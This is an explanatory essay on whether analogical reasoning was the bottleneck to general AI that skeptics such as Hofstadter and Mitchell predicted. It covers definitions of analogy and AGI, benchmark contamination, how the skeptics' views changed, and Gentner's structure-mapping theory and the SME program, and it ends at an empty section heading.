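# Was analogical reasoning the bottleneck to general AI that skeptics predicted?

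## Analogy, general AI and what a bottleneck claim says

Analogical reasoning is the use of one situation to understand another that works the same way, as when teachers explain electric current by comparing it to water in a pipe. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and some of them, along with some AI researchers, came to see it as the centre of human intelligence. Some skeptics reasoned that if intelligence rests on analogy, and computers are nowhere near making analogies as people do, then general AI (AI that can do or learn the full range of intellectual work people can) must be decades or even centuries away.

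AI has changed a great deal since then. Judging how well the argument has held up takes some care because nearly every word in it has more than one meaning.

### What an analogy is

A glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot, because the glove covers the hand and the sock covers the foot. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines two sets of things as analogous if their members stand in the same relations to one another, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The familiar situation is called the source and the new one the target. Someone who knew gloves but had never seen a sock could use the analogy to work out what socks are for. To do so, they would have to match the parts of the source to the parts of the target, glove to sock and hand to foot. This step is called mapping, and it can go wrong when a word is merely associated with the right ones. For example, "glove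 is to hand as sock is to shoe" may sound right because socks and shoes go together, but it fails because a sock does not cover a shoe.

In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) describe how researchers at MIT explained carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by comparing it to water in a bathtub. The tub corresponds to the atmosphere, the tap to emissions, and the drain to whatever removes the gas. People know that the water level falls only when the drain outpaces the tap, so they can infer that carbon dioxide will fall only when removal exceeds emissions, which is much harder to see by thinking about air. They carry over what connects to the flows and ignore the tub's other features. A student who has understood the comparison may also come away with an abstraction, the rule that a stock grows while more flows in than out, which applies equally to cash.

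The bathtub and the atmosphere look nothing alike. Surface similarity is likeness in visible features or wording, and it can exist without any shared relations. Gentner and Smith give the example of a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which look alike from the outside but work quite differently inside.

An analogy is distant, or "far", when its two subjects have little surface similarity. Du and Sun (2026) give an example of each kind in *Effects of generating versus evaluating distant analogies on subsequent relational integration*. A furnace is to coal as a woodstove is to wood, which is a near analogy because both devices burn fuel. A furnace is also to coal as a stomach is to food, which is a distant analogy because the reasoner has to find a wider relation than "burns", that each takes material in and transforms it. Distance is a matter of degree, and Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas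 (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, report from earlier experiments that people generally find near analogies easier.

All these examples supply both the source and the target. In ordinary life a person usually has only the target, the problem at hand, and must find a useful source in memory, which psychologists call retrieval. A perfect score on a test that prints the source next to the target therefore doesn't show that the test-taker can retrieve a source from memory.

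### What a language model has already seen

Petersen and colleagues observe that for a language model, memory is mostly training data. Developers build such a model by showing a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, an enormous amount of text from across the internet. The network predicts how each text continues, and when it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage involves billions or trillions of examples. Further training rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

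A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and explained why each line fitted. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

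Training on so much public text makes analogy hard to test, because a puzzle measures reasoning only if the solver has not seen the answer before, and a model may have seen nearly anything. The line about gloves and socks is old, so a model could complete it from memory. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. Their performance is the same, but their competence, the general ability the examiner wants to measure, may be very different.

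Keeping the questions secret stops a model from learning the questions themselves, but Angulo and colleagues list other ways a model can get help. The training data may include the material someone used to write the questions or, if a question asks for a prediction, reports of the event that settled the answer. New questions may follow a familiar pattern, so that a model can apply the template without doing the reasoning the test was meant to require. A model with web access may also look the answer up during the test.

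The old pattern appears in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. Language models receive the grids as numbers. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), reports that when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours in ARC's scheme, but nobody had told the model about the scheme or named the test. It had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues could not determine how much this raised its score.

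That uncertainty is typical. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 contamination studies, which found no detection method that works consistently. The paper concludes that contamination can rarely be ruled out. This weakens the inference from a high score to a general ability, but it does not show that any particular high score is due to memorisation, and a sceptic who dismisses every result on these grounds is no longer making a testable claim. A better response is to use counterfactual tasks, which change a convention in a familiar puzzle, for example by shuffling the alphabet, so that memorised patterns help less. If the score holds up, memory of the usual version is a poor explanation for it.

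Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can run. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent built on a language model as the model plus its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

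### Two definitions of general AI

There is no agreed definition of general AI, or AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition gives little weight to what a system already knows. The foundation rejects a popular alternative, which defines AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. The reason given in its *ARC-AGI Series* is that a developer with enough training data can "buy" skill at particular tasks without making the system better at learning.

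*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper's checklist is based on a theory of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing. The checklist covers ten broad abilities, including mathematics, hearing and the storage of new memories. Each is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

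Both definitions have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful sense, which makes people an odd standard for generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the checklist does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The choice between the two definitions matters a lot for the argument about analogy. Learning a new skill from little experience looks very much like a task that calls for analogy, so analogy is close to central in ARC Prize's definition. The checklist does not mention analogy by name. Its closest item is induction, the discovery of underlying rules, which is worth 4 points out of 100.

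### Necessity, slowness and sufficiency

A bottleneck claim holds that general AI cannot arrive without one particular ability, and that this ability will be slow to develop. The case for analogy starts from the flexibility of human concepts. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) illustrated this with the concept of a bridge. A vision system of the time could label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, but a person also understands a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and an effort to bridge the gender gap, and can stretch a leg from the couch to the coffee table to make a bridge. Mitchell attributed this flexibility to analogy, called analogy and abstraction key to human learning and reasoning, and judged that no AI system of 2021 was "anywhere close" to forming either in a humanlike way.

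Analogy is important, and machines were far from being able to use it, but a forecast about general AI needs further claims. The argument fails if any one of them is false.

Necessity is the claim that there can be no general AI without human-like analogy. A system that met an accepted definition of general AI but failed at analogies people find easy would refute it. Such a system is hard to describe, because if general AI must be able to acquire any human skill, a system that cannot make analogies is not general by definition. The checklist has the same effect, since a full score requires induction. But a full score also requires telling whether two nonsense words rhyme, which no one thinks is the key to intelligence, so the necessity claim is interesting only if it means that other abilities depend on analogy. A system that learned unfamiliar tasks and did good work across many fields while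 remaining poor at analogy would be evidence against that claim.

Slowness is the claim that human-like analogy will take decades, or will need a new kind of system. It is false if AI of the existing kind gets there within a few years. The dates deserve more weight than the kind of system because they are easier to check. A reasoning model, for example, is still a neural network trained mostly on text, but with another round of training and more computing time per answer. A sceptic could call these additions the missing ingredient, a critic of the sceptic could call them more of the same, and it is not obvious who would be right. A prediction about "a new kind of system" can therefore be defended after almost any outcome. A statement without a date, such as "nowhere close", is a forecast only if combined with an assumption about how fast AI will progress.

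Sufficiency is the claim that once machines reach human-like analogy, generality follows. The bottleneck metaphor encourages this claim, because removing a bottleneck is supposed to free everything held up behind it. A system that excelled at analogy but still could not do much of what people do would be evidence against the claim. ARC Prize evidently doubts that success on its own puzzles would be sufficient, since it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its performance, and in 2025 they thought the weakest was probably long-term memory storage, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. If an engine has several bad parts, repairing one may barely improve how it runs.

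The sceptics' conclusion that general AI is far off depends on both the premise that general AI requires analogical reasoning and the premise that progress on analogical reasoning will be slow. If either premise is false, the argument fails, although general AI might still be far off for another reason, such as the difficulty of memory. The sceptics don't need to assume that analogical reasoning is sufficient for general AI, but their opponents do if they want to conclude from solved analogy puzzles that general AI is near.

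### Human-like in what sense

Each of these claims contains the phrase "human-like", which can refer to results or to process. A machine is human-like in its results if it solves the analogies people solve, about as reliably and with about as much help. It is human-like in its process if it solves them the way people do, by finding shared relations and mapping one situation onto the other. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* opens with the line "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", which could mean either. ARC Prize measures results by counting the actions a player needs to get through an unfamiliar game, and by that measure GPT-6 Astra did better than the typical human tester on nearly every level. The model also tracked the games in a dense algebraic shorthand that it invented. No one knows whether people do anything similar in their heads.

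If the bottleneck claim is about results, researchers can use test scores to check whether progress on analogy was slow, allowing for contamination and the test harness. Perfect scores are not required, because people miss distant analogies too. Gentner reports that they mostly fail to recall a useful case from memory when it looks different on the surface. If the claim is about process, correct answers are weak evidence. Researchers have to look at which mistakes a model makes, how its answers change when the puzzle is altered, and what happens inside the network.

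The process reading also makes the claim that analogy is necessary for general AI much bolder, because it now means that the human route to general intelligence is the only one. A sceptic who holds this reading can accept every test score without conceding that machines make analogies as people do. But the sceptic must then explain why general AI would require the human process if another process delivers the same results.

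## What the skeptics argued and how long they expected it to take

The skeptics who considered analogy central to intelligence wrote at length about why it was hard for machines, but they almost never estimated when machines would manage it. Most of the long timescales now attributed to them come from interviews they gave years later, or from readers who converted "nowhere close" into a number of years.

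Three skeptics matter most here. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who became famous for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held the boldest view of analogy. Melanie Mitchell, who studied under Hofstadter and built the analogy program Copycat with him, used that view to criticize modern AI. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote less about analogy, but Mitchell adopted his argument about test scores.

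### Hofstadter on the core of thought

In 1995 Hofstadter reviewed a book by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard, who had written a program that found analogies between situations. It could match the run-up to the Gulf War with the run-up to the Second World War, pairing Saddam Hussein with Hitler and Iraq with Germany. Hofstadter pointed out that Holyoak and Thagard had reduced each war to only two lines of formal notation, which for the Gulf War amounted to "Saddam is president of Iraq" and "Iraq invades Kuwait". The program had no information about what a president or an invasion is. It used only the fact that one symbol came second in the first line and first in the next, so any two lines with that pattern would have worked as well. Given "five is greater than two" and "two is twice one", the program could match Saddam to the number five and Iraq to the number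 two.

Hofstadter complained that people had already done the hard part before the computer started. A real war doesn't come with a list of its parts, so someone has to see what it is essentially about. Hofstadter called this extracting the gist, and he thought the ability to do it was the key to analogy and "indeed, to all intelligence". How people get from a story to its gist seemed to him as deep a mystery as any in cognitive science.

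Hofstadter, in *Presidential Lectures*, set out the larger theory in a text from 2001. It runs roughly like this:

1. Every concept a person has is a bundle of analogies.
2. Thinking consists of moving from one concept to another.
3. People make each of those moves by analogy.
4. So analogy is very nearly all there is to thinking.

Hofstadter's evidence is mostly about words. English speakers call the dry land behind a mountain range a rain shadow, and they would understand someone who called the green patch under a tree after a snowfall a snow shadow. A young swimmer can compete in the shadow of her mother, who swam at the Olympics. A war can cast a shadow on a population decades later because of the births it prevented. To use the word "shadow" like this, a person has to match something new with something in memory that differs from it in many ways. Hofstadter counted every such inexact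 match as an analogy, including the one that lets a person recognize a duck.

This breadth makes it hard to base a forecast on the theory. If recognising a duck is an analogy, then image-recognition software was already making small analogies, and the claim that machines can't make analogies has to mean that they can't make deep ones. It is not clear where the deep ones begin. Hofstadter allowed that his view might be "overly ambitious" and even "somewhat wrong". The theory is also about human minds. To get a prediction about computers from it, a reader has to assume that machines can think only in the way people do, and that they are a long way from doing so.

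Hofstadter had made a similar bottleneck prediction about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that no program would be able to beat every human player unless it had general intelligence. He had been persuaded by Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, who argued that strong players see at a glance what kind of position they are in and what strategy it calls for. The programs of the 1970s searched through possible moves instead, and Hearst thought they would never reach the top without the human kind of perception. The prediction failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible moves much faster. Hearst was right about how people play, but wrong that a program had to play the same way to beat them.

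In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter recalled feeling in about 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, that it would take "hundreds of years" for anything to come close to a human mind. Mitchell, in a 2019 book for general readers, reported a milder version, that until fairly recently Hofstadter had seen no chance of human-level AI in his own lifetime or his children's. Both are recollections, and someone describing a shock may remember being more confident beforehand than they were. In the interview, Hofstadter attributed the long wait to the rigidity of computers and didn't single out analogy.

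### Mitchell on what deep learning lacked

By 2021 the leading approach in AI was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Mitchell, in her review of research on abstraction and analogy from that year, argued that these networks lacked something that more data of the same kind would not supply. Her argument, put together from the review and her other statements of the time, goes as follows:

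1. People handle new situations by making analogies to ones they already know.
2. Deep-learning systems can't do this, which is at least part of the reason they fail when a situation differs from their training.
3. Training them on more examples misses the point, because the essence of abstraction is to learn from very few.
4. So human-level AI will need some further idea, and nobody has it yet.

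One of her favourite examples was a program that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle slightly up the screen, a change a person would hardly notice, the program had to relearn the game from scratch.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributed the repeated failure of forecasts of human-level AI to four mistakes. People take success at a narrow task as progress toward general AI. They assume that what is hard for humans must be hard for machines. They describe programs with words such as "learn" and "understand" and are misled by those words. And they treat intelligence as if it depended on the brain alone and not the body. She thought machines lacked common sense, which she took to include a baby's grasp of space, time and causes, and the ability to abstract and make analogies.

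Analogy is one ingredient among several in that list, a more modest position than Hofstadter's. Mitchell gave it a bigger role a few months later in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. She said that analogy was also central to the other abilities people propose as the key to AI, such as common sense and the recall of useful memories. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2022) called concepts and analogies "the most important open problems in AI".

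None of these texts gives a date for human-level AI. The closest to a checkable prediction is in Melanie Mitchell's interview with Quanta Magazine. She said some people would argue that systems like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, would eventually learn to abstract if they had enough data. She added, "But I don't think so." Her prediction is about a method and has no deadline, but it can still be wrong. She also thought a machine would probably need some kind of body before it could make humanlike analogies.

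Mitchell gave a long timescale only once, in her 2019 book. It describes a meeting at Google in May 2014 at which several of the company's researchers predicted human-level AI within about 30 years. Mitchell recalled having thought that AI "would not get there in a century, let alone 30 years", because human intelligence as a whole is so complex. She was recalling, five years later, what she had thought before the meeting, and in the same passage she asked herself whether she had been underestimating AI. The book also mentions true AI being centuries away, but as one side of a divide in the field, with the other side holding that it is very near, and not as her own forecast.

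On a podcast in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell gave her clearest explanation of why she expected slow progress. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had based his early dates for superhuman AI on the exponential improvement of computer hardware. Mitchell replied that human knowledge of how intelligence works was not growing exponentially, so she didn't expect anyone to reproduce it soon. Her reply assumes that people must understand an ability before they can build it. If training can produce abilities that nobody understands, slow progress in cognitive science is no longer a reason to expect slow progress in AI.

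### Chollet on skill that developers buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. A person who plays well must have learned the game using a general ability that would also have served for many other things. A machine may play well because engineers wrote the skill in by hand or trained it on an enormous number of games. This is the reasoning behind the ARC Prize Foundation's remark that developers can "buy" skill. When they do, a high score doesn't show how the system would do on a task its makers had not prepared it for. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to pick up new skills across a broad range. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and designed the ARC puzzles to measure it.

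AI researchers have long complained that critics move the goalposts by deciding, after a computer does something clever, that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answered that the critics had a point, because the intelligence in a chess program belonged to the researchers who wrote it. Skeptics could use that argument to dismiss any achievement unless they said beforehand what would count as success. To his credit, Chollet did so by publishing a test.

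Chollet argues that a high score at chess doesn't prove that a machine learns efficiently. That would be true whether machines became efficient learners next year or never, so skeptics who cite Chollet in support of a long wait need a separate argument for the timescale.

He also conceded that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only one particular task done. His opponents could reply that if developers trained a system to be skilled at nearly everything, it would be as useful as a general intelligence on every task that resembled its training, and would fall short only on tasks that were new in some deeper way. The argument leaves open how common such tasks are in ordinary work and in science, and therefore how much the shortfall would matter.

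### "One hundred Nobel prizes away"

Instead of giving a date, people in this debate often say that human-like AI is "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Mitchell uses the phrase in her 2019 book to describe how remote the goal looked when Hofstadter started working on AI in the 1970s. She credits it to the mathematician Jack Schwartz, whom another mathematician, Gian-Carlo Rota, quoted in a 1997 collection of essays.

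Schwartz was talking about intelligent machines in general, and his doubts about the field had little to do with analogy. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1992), Kac, Rota and Schwartz judged AI researchers to be far from their ultimate goal, but credited them with results that had proved useful elsewhere, such as in the design of programming languages. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, replied to one of Schwartz's papers with *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987). As McCarthy understood him, Schwartz wanted researchers to find precise mathematical problems within AI's confused goals and solve those. McCarthy objected that too few of the mechanisms of intelligence correspond to problems that mathematics can solve.

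Converting the phrase into years, or even reading it as "centuries", requires an assumption about how often a Nobel prize goes to work that brings AI closer. There are three Nobel prizes in the sciences each year, so if all of them counted, a hundred would take about 33 years. If only one a year did, the wait would be a century, and if only one a decade did, it would be a millennium.

### Skeptics with other reasons

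Hofstadter never doubted that a machine could think. He reasoned that a brain is a physical object and that a computer can in principle simulate one. According to Mitchell's book, he regarded philosophers such as John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus as "the enemy" because they said that it was impossible. If thinking machines arrive early, people who believed they were possible but distant are wrong, but people who believe that no program can ever really think may still call a machine that passes every test an imitation. Mitchell belongs in Hofstadter's camp, and on the 2022 podcast she said that she didn't necessarily consider herself an AI skeptic.

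Dreyfus also had a more practical argument, which Mitchell quoted with approval. He accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", the belief that any improvement in their programs, however trivial, is progress along a continuous road to real intelligence. In Dreyfus's view, the obstacle on that road was common sense. A machine that matched relations perfectly would still face it if it knew nothing about everyday life. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. This comparison assumes what the argument has to show, because everyone knows why climbing trees can't lead to the moon, but in 2021 nobody knew whether predicting text could lead to general AI.

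After their program mastered the board game Go, researchers at Google DeepMind called it one of "the most challenging of domains." The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is far more challenging for a machine, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. On this view, machines lack several abilities, so an advance in analogy alone would not be enough.

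Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to the training data. *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, quotes a 2022 article in which LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if its training went on "until the heat death of the universe". Developers now train their models on images and other material as well, so the success of those models doesn't refute the claim, which has become hard to test.

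### The case for scale

The opposing view was that a machine could learn to make analogies without anyone designing it to. To predict how a text continues, a network has to capture whatever the text depends on, including how people and things in the world are related. Bigger networks trained on more text predict better, so on this view abilities such as abstraction should emerge during training, even if nobody has a theory of them. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview quoted in The Yale Review essay. He said that a network that learns to predict the next word is "learning a world model", which includes people's hopes and motivations.

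Some years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had argued that the field was "a few orders of magnitude off" because the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks of the time had billions. He said better hardware would close the gap. Mitchell cited this as an example of the belief that intelligence is all in the brain.

Unlike the analogy skeptics, the believers in rapid progress published dates, many of which Mitchell collected. In 2008 Shane Legg, later a cofounder of DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In surveys published in 2016 and 2018, AI researchers typically estimated even odds of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2060, so a skeptic who expected a wait of a century or more disagreed with most of the field as well as with its enthusiasts.

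She also listed failed predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Given this record, it was reasonable in 2021 to put little trust in confident predictions of a date.

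It was less reasonable to conclude that scale would not work, since optimists can choose the right method and still misjudge how long it will take. Much of Mitchell's evidence also came from networks trained on a single task, such as playing Breakout or labelling photographs, whereas GPT-3 was trained on text about almost everything. A narrow network's failure to transfer its skill to other tasks was weak evidence about what a broad one would do with a hundred times the data.

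### How the positions moved

Hofstadter, a vocal critic of earlier language models, publicly changed his mind in 2023. In a podcast interview that year, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might very soon be more intelligent than people. Asked how soon, he replied that part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea.

The change was less sudden than it looked. According to Mitchell's book, Hofstadter told the engineers at the 2014 Google meeting that he was "terrified" and admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. Music had shaken him even more. A program called EMI composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin. When he had it played alongside a genuine one at a leading music school, many of the teachers thought the program's piece was the real Chopin.

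In an email interview, *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), Hofstadter recalled writing an essay in about 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether the machines that succeed humanity would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in June 2025 he was wondering whether to make it 2033. He told Horgan that he couldn't give a time frame, and a title isn't really a forecast. But he moved the date 400 years closer well before there were any large language models, which fits poorly with the idea that he still expected a wait of centuries when ChatGPT appeared.

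Hofstadter gave up the belief that progress would be slow. He said in 2023 that the mind might be less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books, and that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. This doesn't require him to give up the theory that analogy is the core of thought. If the theory is right and machines have begun to think, then they have begun to make analogies. But one person's change of mind can't settle whether they have, and he noted that the systems of 2023 still made a great many mistakes.

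Mitchell has also changed her view, though by less. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, she said she had been most surprised in recent years by how far AI had come just by training on huge amounts of human language and images. "I never would've dreamed it," she said. In 2021, she had said that nearly the same method would not lead to abstraction.

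The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded Mitchell that she had also told him in 2021 that machines seemed unable to transfer their brilliance to any domain they hadn't trained on. She replied that she had been talking about the Atari program. A language model has trained on everything, she said, so it may never have to transfer anything, and she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in such a case. They also discussed an AI model that had recently solved a long-standing problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell called this creative, though she wondered how many wrong paths the model had gone down first. She recalled a program from decades ago that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left people to pick the few good results out of the junk. But she also said that today's models are "pretty good at taking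 things from one area" and combining them with another. That is a large concession about results, since in 2021 she had called neural networks very bad at carrying what they learn from one situation to another.

Mitchell's remaining doubts are mainly about how AI works. She describes it as an alien intelligence that learns and reasons quite differently from people. She told Quanta Magazine that it can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked questions about the story. The Yale Review essay calls such intelligence "jagged", because skill at one problem is a poor guide to skill at a similar one. In its example, researchers at Apple took a sum about a boy picking kiwis over three days and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small. Changes of this kind made several models do much worse. The essay dates that finding to 2025, and developers release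 improved models every few months, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The essay attributes the jaggedness to AI having no body, no drives of its own and no stake in what happens. Mitchell already suspected in 2021 that a body was necessary, but at that time she put analogy first.

She also doubts that success in one field will spread to others. Deep Blue's victory at chess did not lead to broader advances, she pointed out, and mathematics might turn out the same way. The comparison seems weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that now solve mathematical problems were, as she said herself, trained on everything. Her point about jobs is stronger. A radiologist does more than read scans, so a model that beats doctors at reading them may still be unable to do the job.

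Before the Google meeting in 2014, Mitchell had thought that general AI would take more than a century. In the 2026 essay she offers no date and doubts that anyone has become much better at predicting the future of AI.

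## How cognitive scientists explain analogy

Skeptics who say that machines don't make analogies the way people do need an account of how people make them. Cognitive scientists have proposed several and turned the best known into computer programs, which required them to specify every step. They disagree about which step is hardest. One school focuses on how people match two situations they already understand. Hofstadter's school holds that the main difficulty is understanding the situations to begin with.

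### Gentner's structure-mapping theory

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) argues that an analogy depends on shared relations rather than on how much two things have in common overall. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

Gentner classified what a person knows about a situation by its form. An attribute describes a single thing, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation links two or more things, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it". According to the theory, people who interpret an analogy drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and favor relations that higher-order relations connect into a system.

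Her main example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system:

| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| The planet is some distance from the sun | The electron is some distance from the nucleus |
| The sun and the planet attract each other | The nucleus and the electron attract each other |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
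| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Nothing carries over |
| The sun is yellow | Nothing carries over |

Three constraints produce this table. The first is one-to-one correspondence, which means that each thing in the source matches at most one thing in the target, so the nucleus can't match the sun in one row and the planet in another. The second came to be called parallel connectivity after 1983. It requires that if two relations match, the things they relate must also match, in the same roles. If "revolves around" in the source matches "revolves around" in the target, the planet must match the electron and the sun must match the nucleus.

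Neither of these explains why "more massive than" carries over and "hotter than" doesn't, since the two have exactly the same form. That takes the third constraint, systematicity, which is the preference for relations that belong to a connected system. The first four rows of the table depend on one another through the laws of motion. The sun and the planet pull on each other with the same force F, so

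F = (mass of planet) × (acceleration of planet) = (mass of sun) × (acceleration of sun),

and the lighter body has to accelerate more. If the planet were the more massive of the two, the sun would revolve around it. If the attraction became weaker, the distance would grow. Equations of the same form hold for the atom, with an electrical force in place of gravity. Temperature appears in none of them, so a person could change it without disturbing anything else in the system. Gentner didn't suppose that people work through the equations. A vague sense that force, mass and motion hang together is enough.

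Systematicity is a preference for connected facts, whatever the facts are about. Suppose someone who hears that heat is like water knows that a vessel of water may have a lid on top and that water flows out of a punctured vessel. The second fact is more useful for understanding why a house gets cold. Gentner thought a rule that people prefer facts about causes would restrict analogy too much, since good analogies can rest on other kinds of connection. A rule that people prefer "appropriate" facts would have been too vague to apply. Systematicity favors the fact about the puncture without either rule, because "causes" connects several statements and "on top of" connects none. It also allows for analogies that are coherent but false, which a theory of analogy must do because people often make them.

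There is decent evidence that people have this preference. When Gentner asked people to write out their interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, though they included more attributes when describing the same objects separately. They also gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most about relations. But these findings concern which interpretation people reach, and several different procedures could produce it.

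### The Structure-Mapping Engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes one such procedure, a program usually called SME. The program takes two lists of statements in logical notation. In the paper's simplest example, the source is a pipe connecting a beaker of water to a narrower vial. The source list includes the facts that the pressure is greater in the beaker, that water flows through the pipe to the vial, and that the pressure difference causes the flow. It also includes distracting facts, such as that the beaker is wider and that water is a liquid with a flat top. The target is a bar connecting hot coffee to an ice cube. The target list includes the facts that the coffee has the higher temperature, that heat flows along the bar to the ice cube, and that coffee is also a liquid with a flat top, but it gives no cause for the heat flow.

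SME then goes through four steps:

1. It makes local matches by pairing statements that use the same relation. "Flow" goes with "flow". The target contains "greater" only once, for temperature, so SME pairs it with the greater pressure and also, as a rival possibility, with the greater diameter. For each pair of statements SME also pairs the things they are about, such as the beaker with the coffee. This gives 14 local matches.
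2. It combines the local matches into the largest groups that respect one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity. Water can't go with both heat and coffee in the same group. Three groups result. One rests on pressure and flow, one on diameter, and one on the fact that water and coffee are both flat-topped liquids.
3. It looks in the source for statements that connect to a group but are missing from the target, and copies them across with the names changed. In the pressure group this yields a new statement, that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. Falkenhainer and colleagues call this a candidate inference, because it is only a guess, and SME has no means of checking whether it is true.
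4. It scores each group. A match between two relations passes 80% of its own weight down to the matches between the things they relate, so a pair of objects beneath several layers of matching relations collects a high score. The score of a group is the sum of its matches, and the pressure group wins.

The fourth step gives systematicity a numerical score. When Falkenhainer and colleagues ran SME on the solar system and the atom, the standard interpretation scored 6.03. Another interpretation paired the same objects but matched the difference in temperature between the sun and the planet with the difference in mass between the nucleus and the electron. It scored 4.04, mainly because temperature was not part of a matching system of relations. They noted that the ranking would reverse if the target were a home heating system.

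They also compared SME with people, using short stories. In one, a hawk named Karla survives a hunter's attack and gives him the feathers he wants for his arrows, and he promises not to shoot at hawks again. In another, a small country makes a similar deal with a warlike neighbor that wants its computers. In the third, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later kills her with an arrow made with them. People judged the country story a sounder match for Karla's story than the eagle story, although the eagle story was more likely to remind them of Karla's. SME scored the country story at 22.4 and the eagle story at 16.8. Its scores agreed well with people's judgments overall, but there were only five sets of stories, and the researchers had translated all of them into logic themselves.

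One of their experiments shows how much SME's results depend on that translation. Normally SME matches two relations only if they have the same name. When Falkenhainer and colleagues removed this requirement, the comparison of water and heat produced 74 local matches instead of 14, and 26 groups instead of three. Four groups tied for the highest score. Two added nonsensical matches to the sensible interpretation, such as pairing the beaker's diameter with the coffee's being a liquid, and the other two were based on the irrelevant difference in diameter. SME found the right answer in the original run partly because whoever wrote the two lists had used the word "flow" in both.

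### Constraint satisfaction and timing

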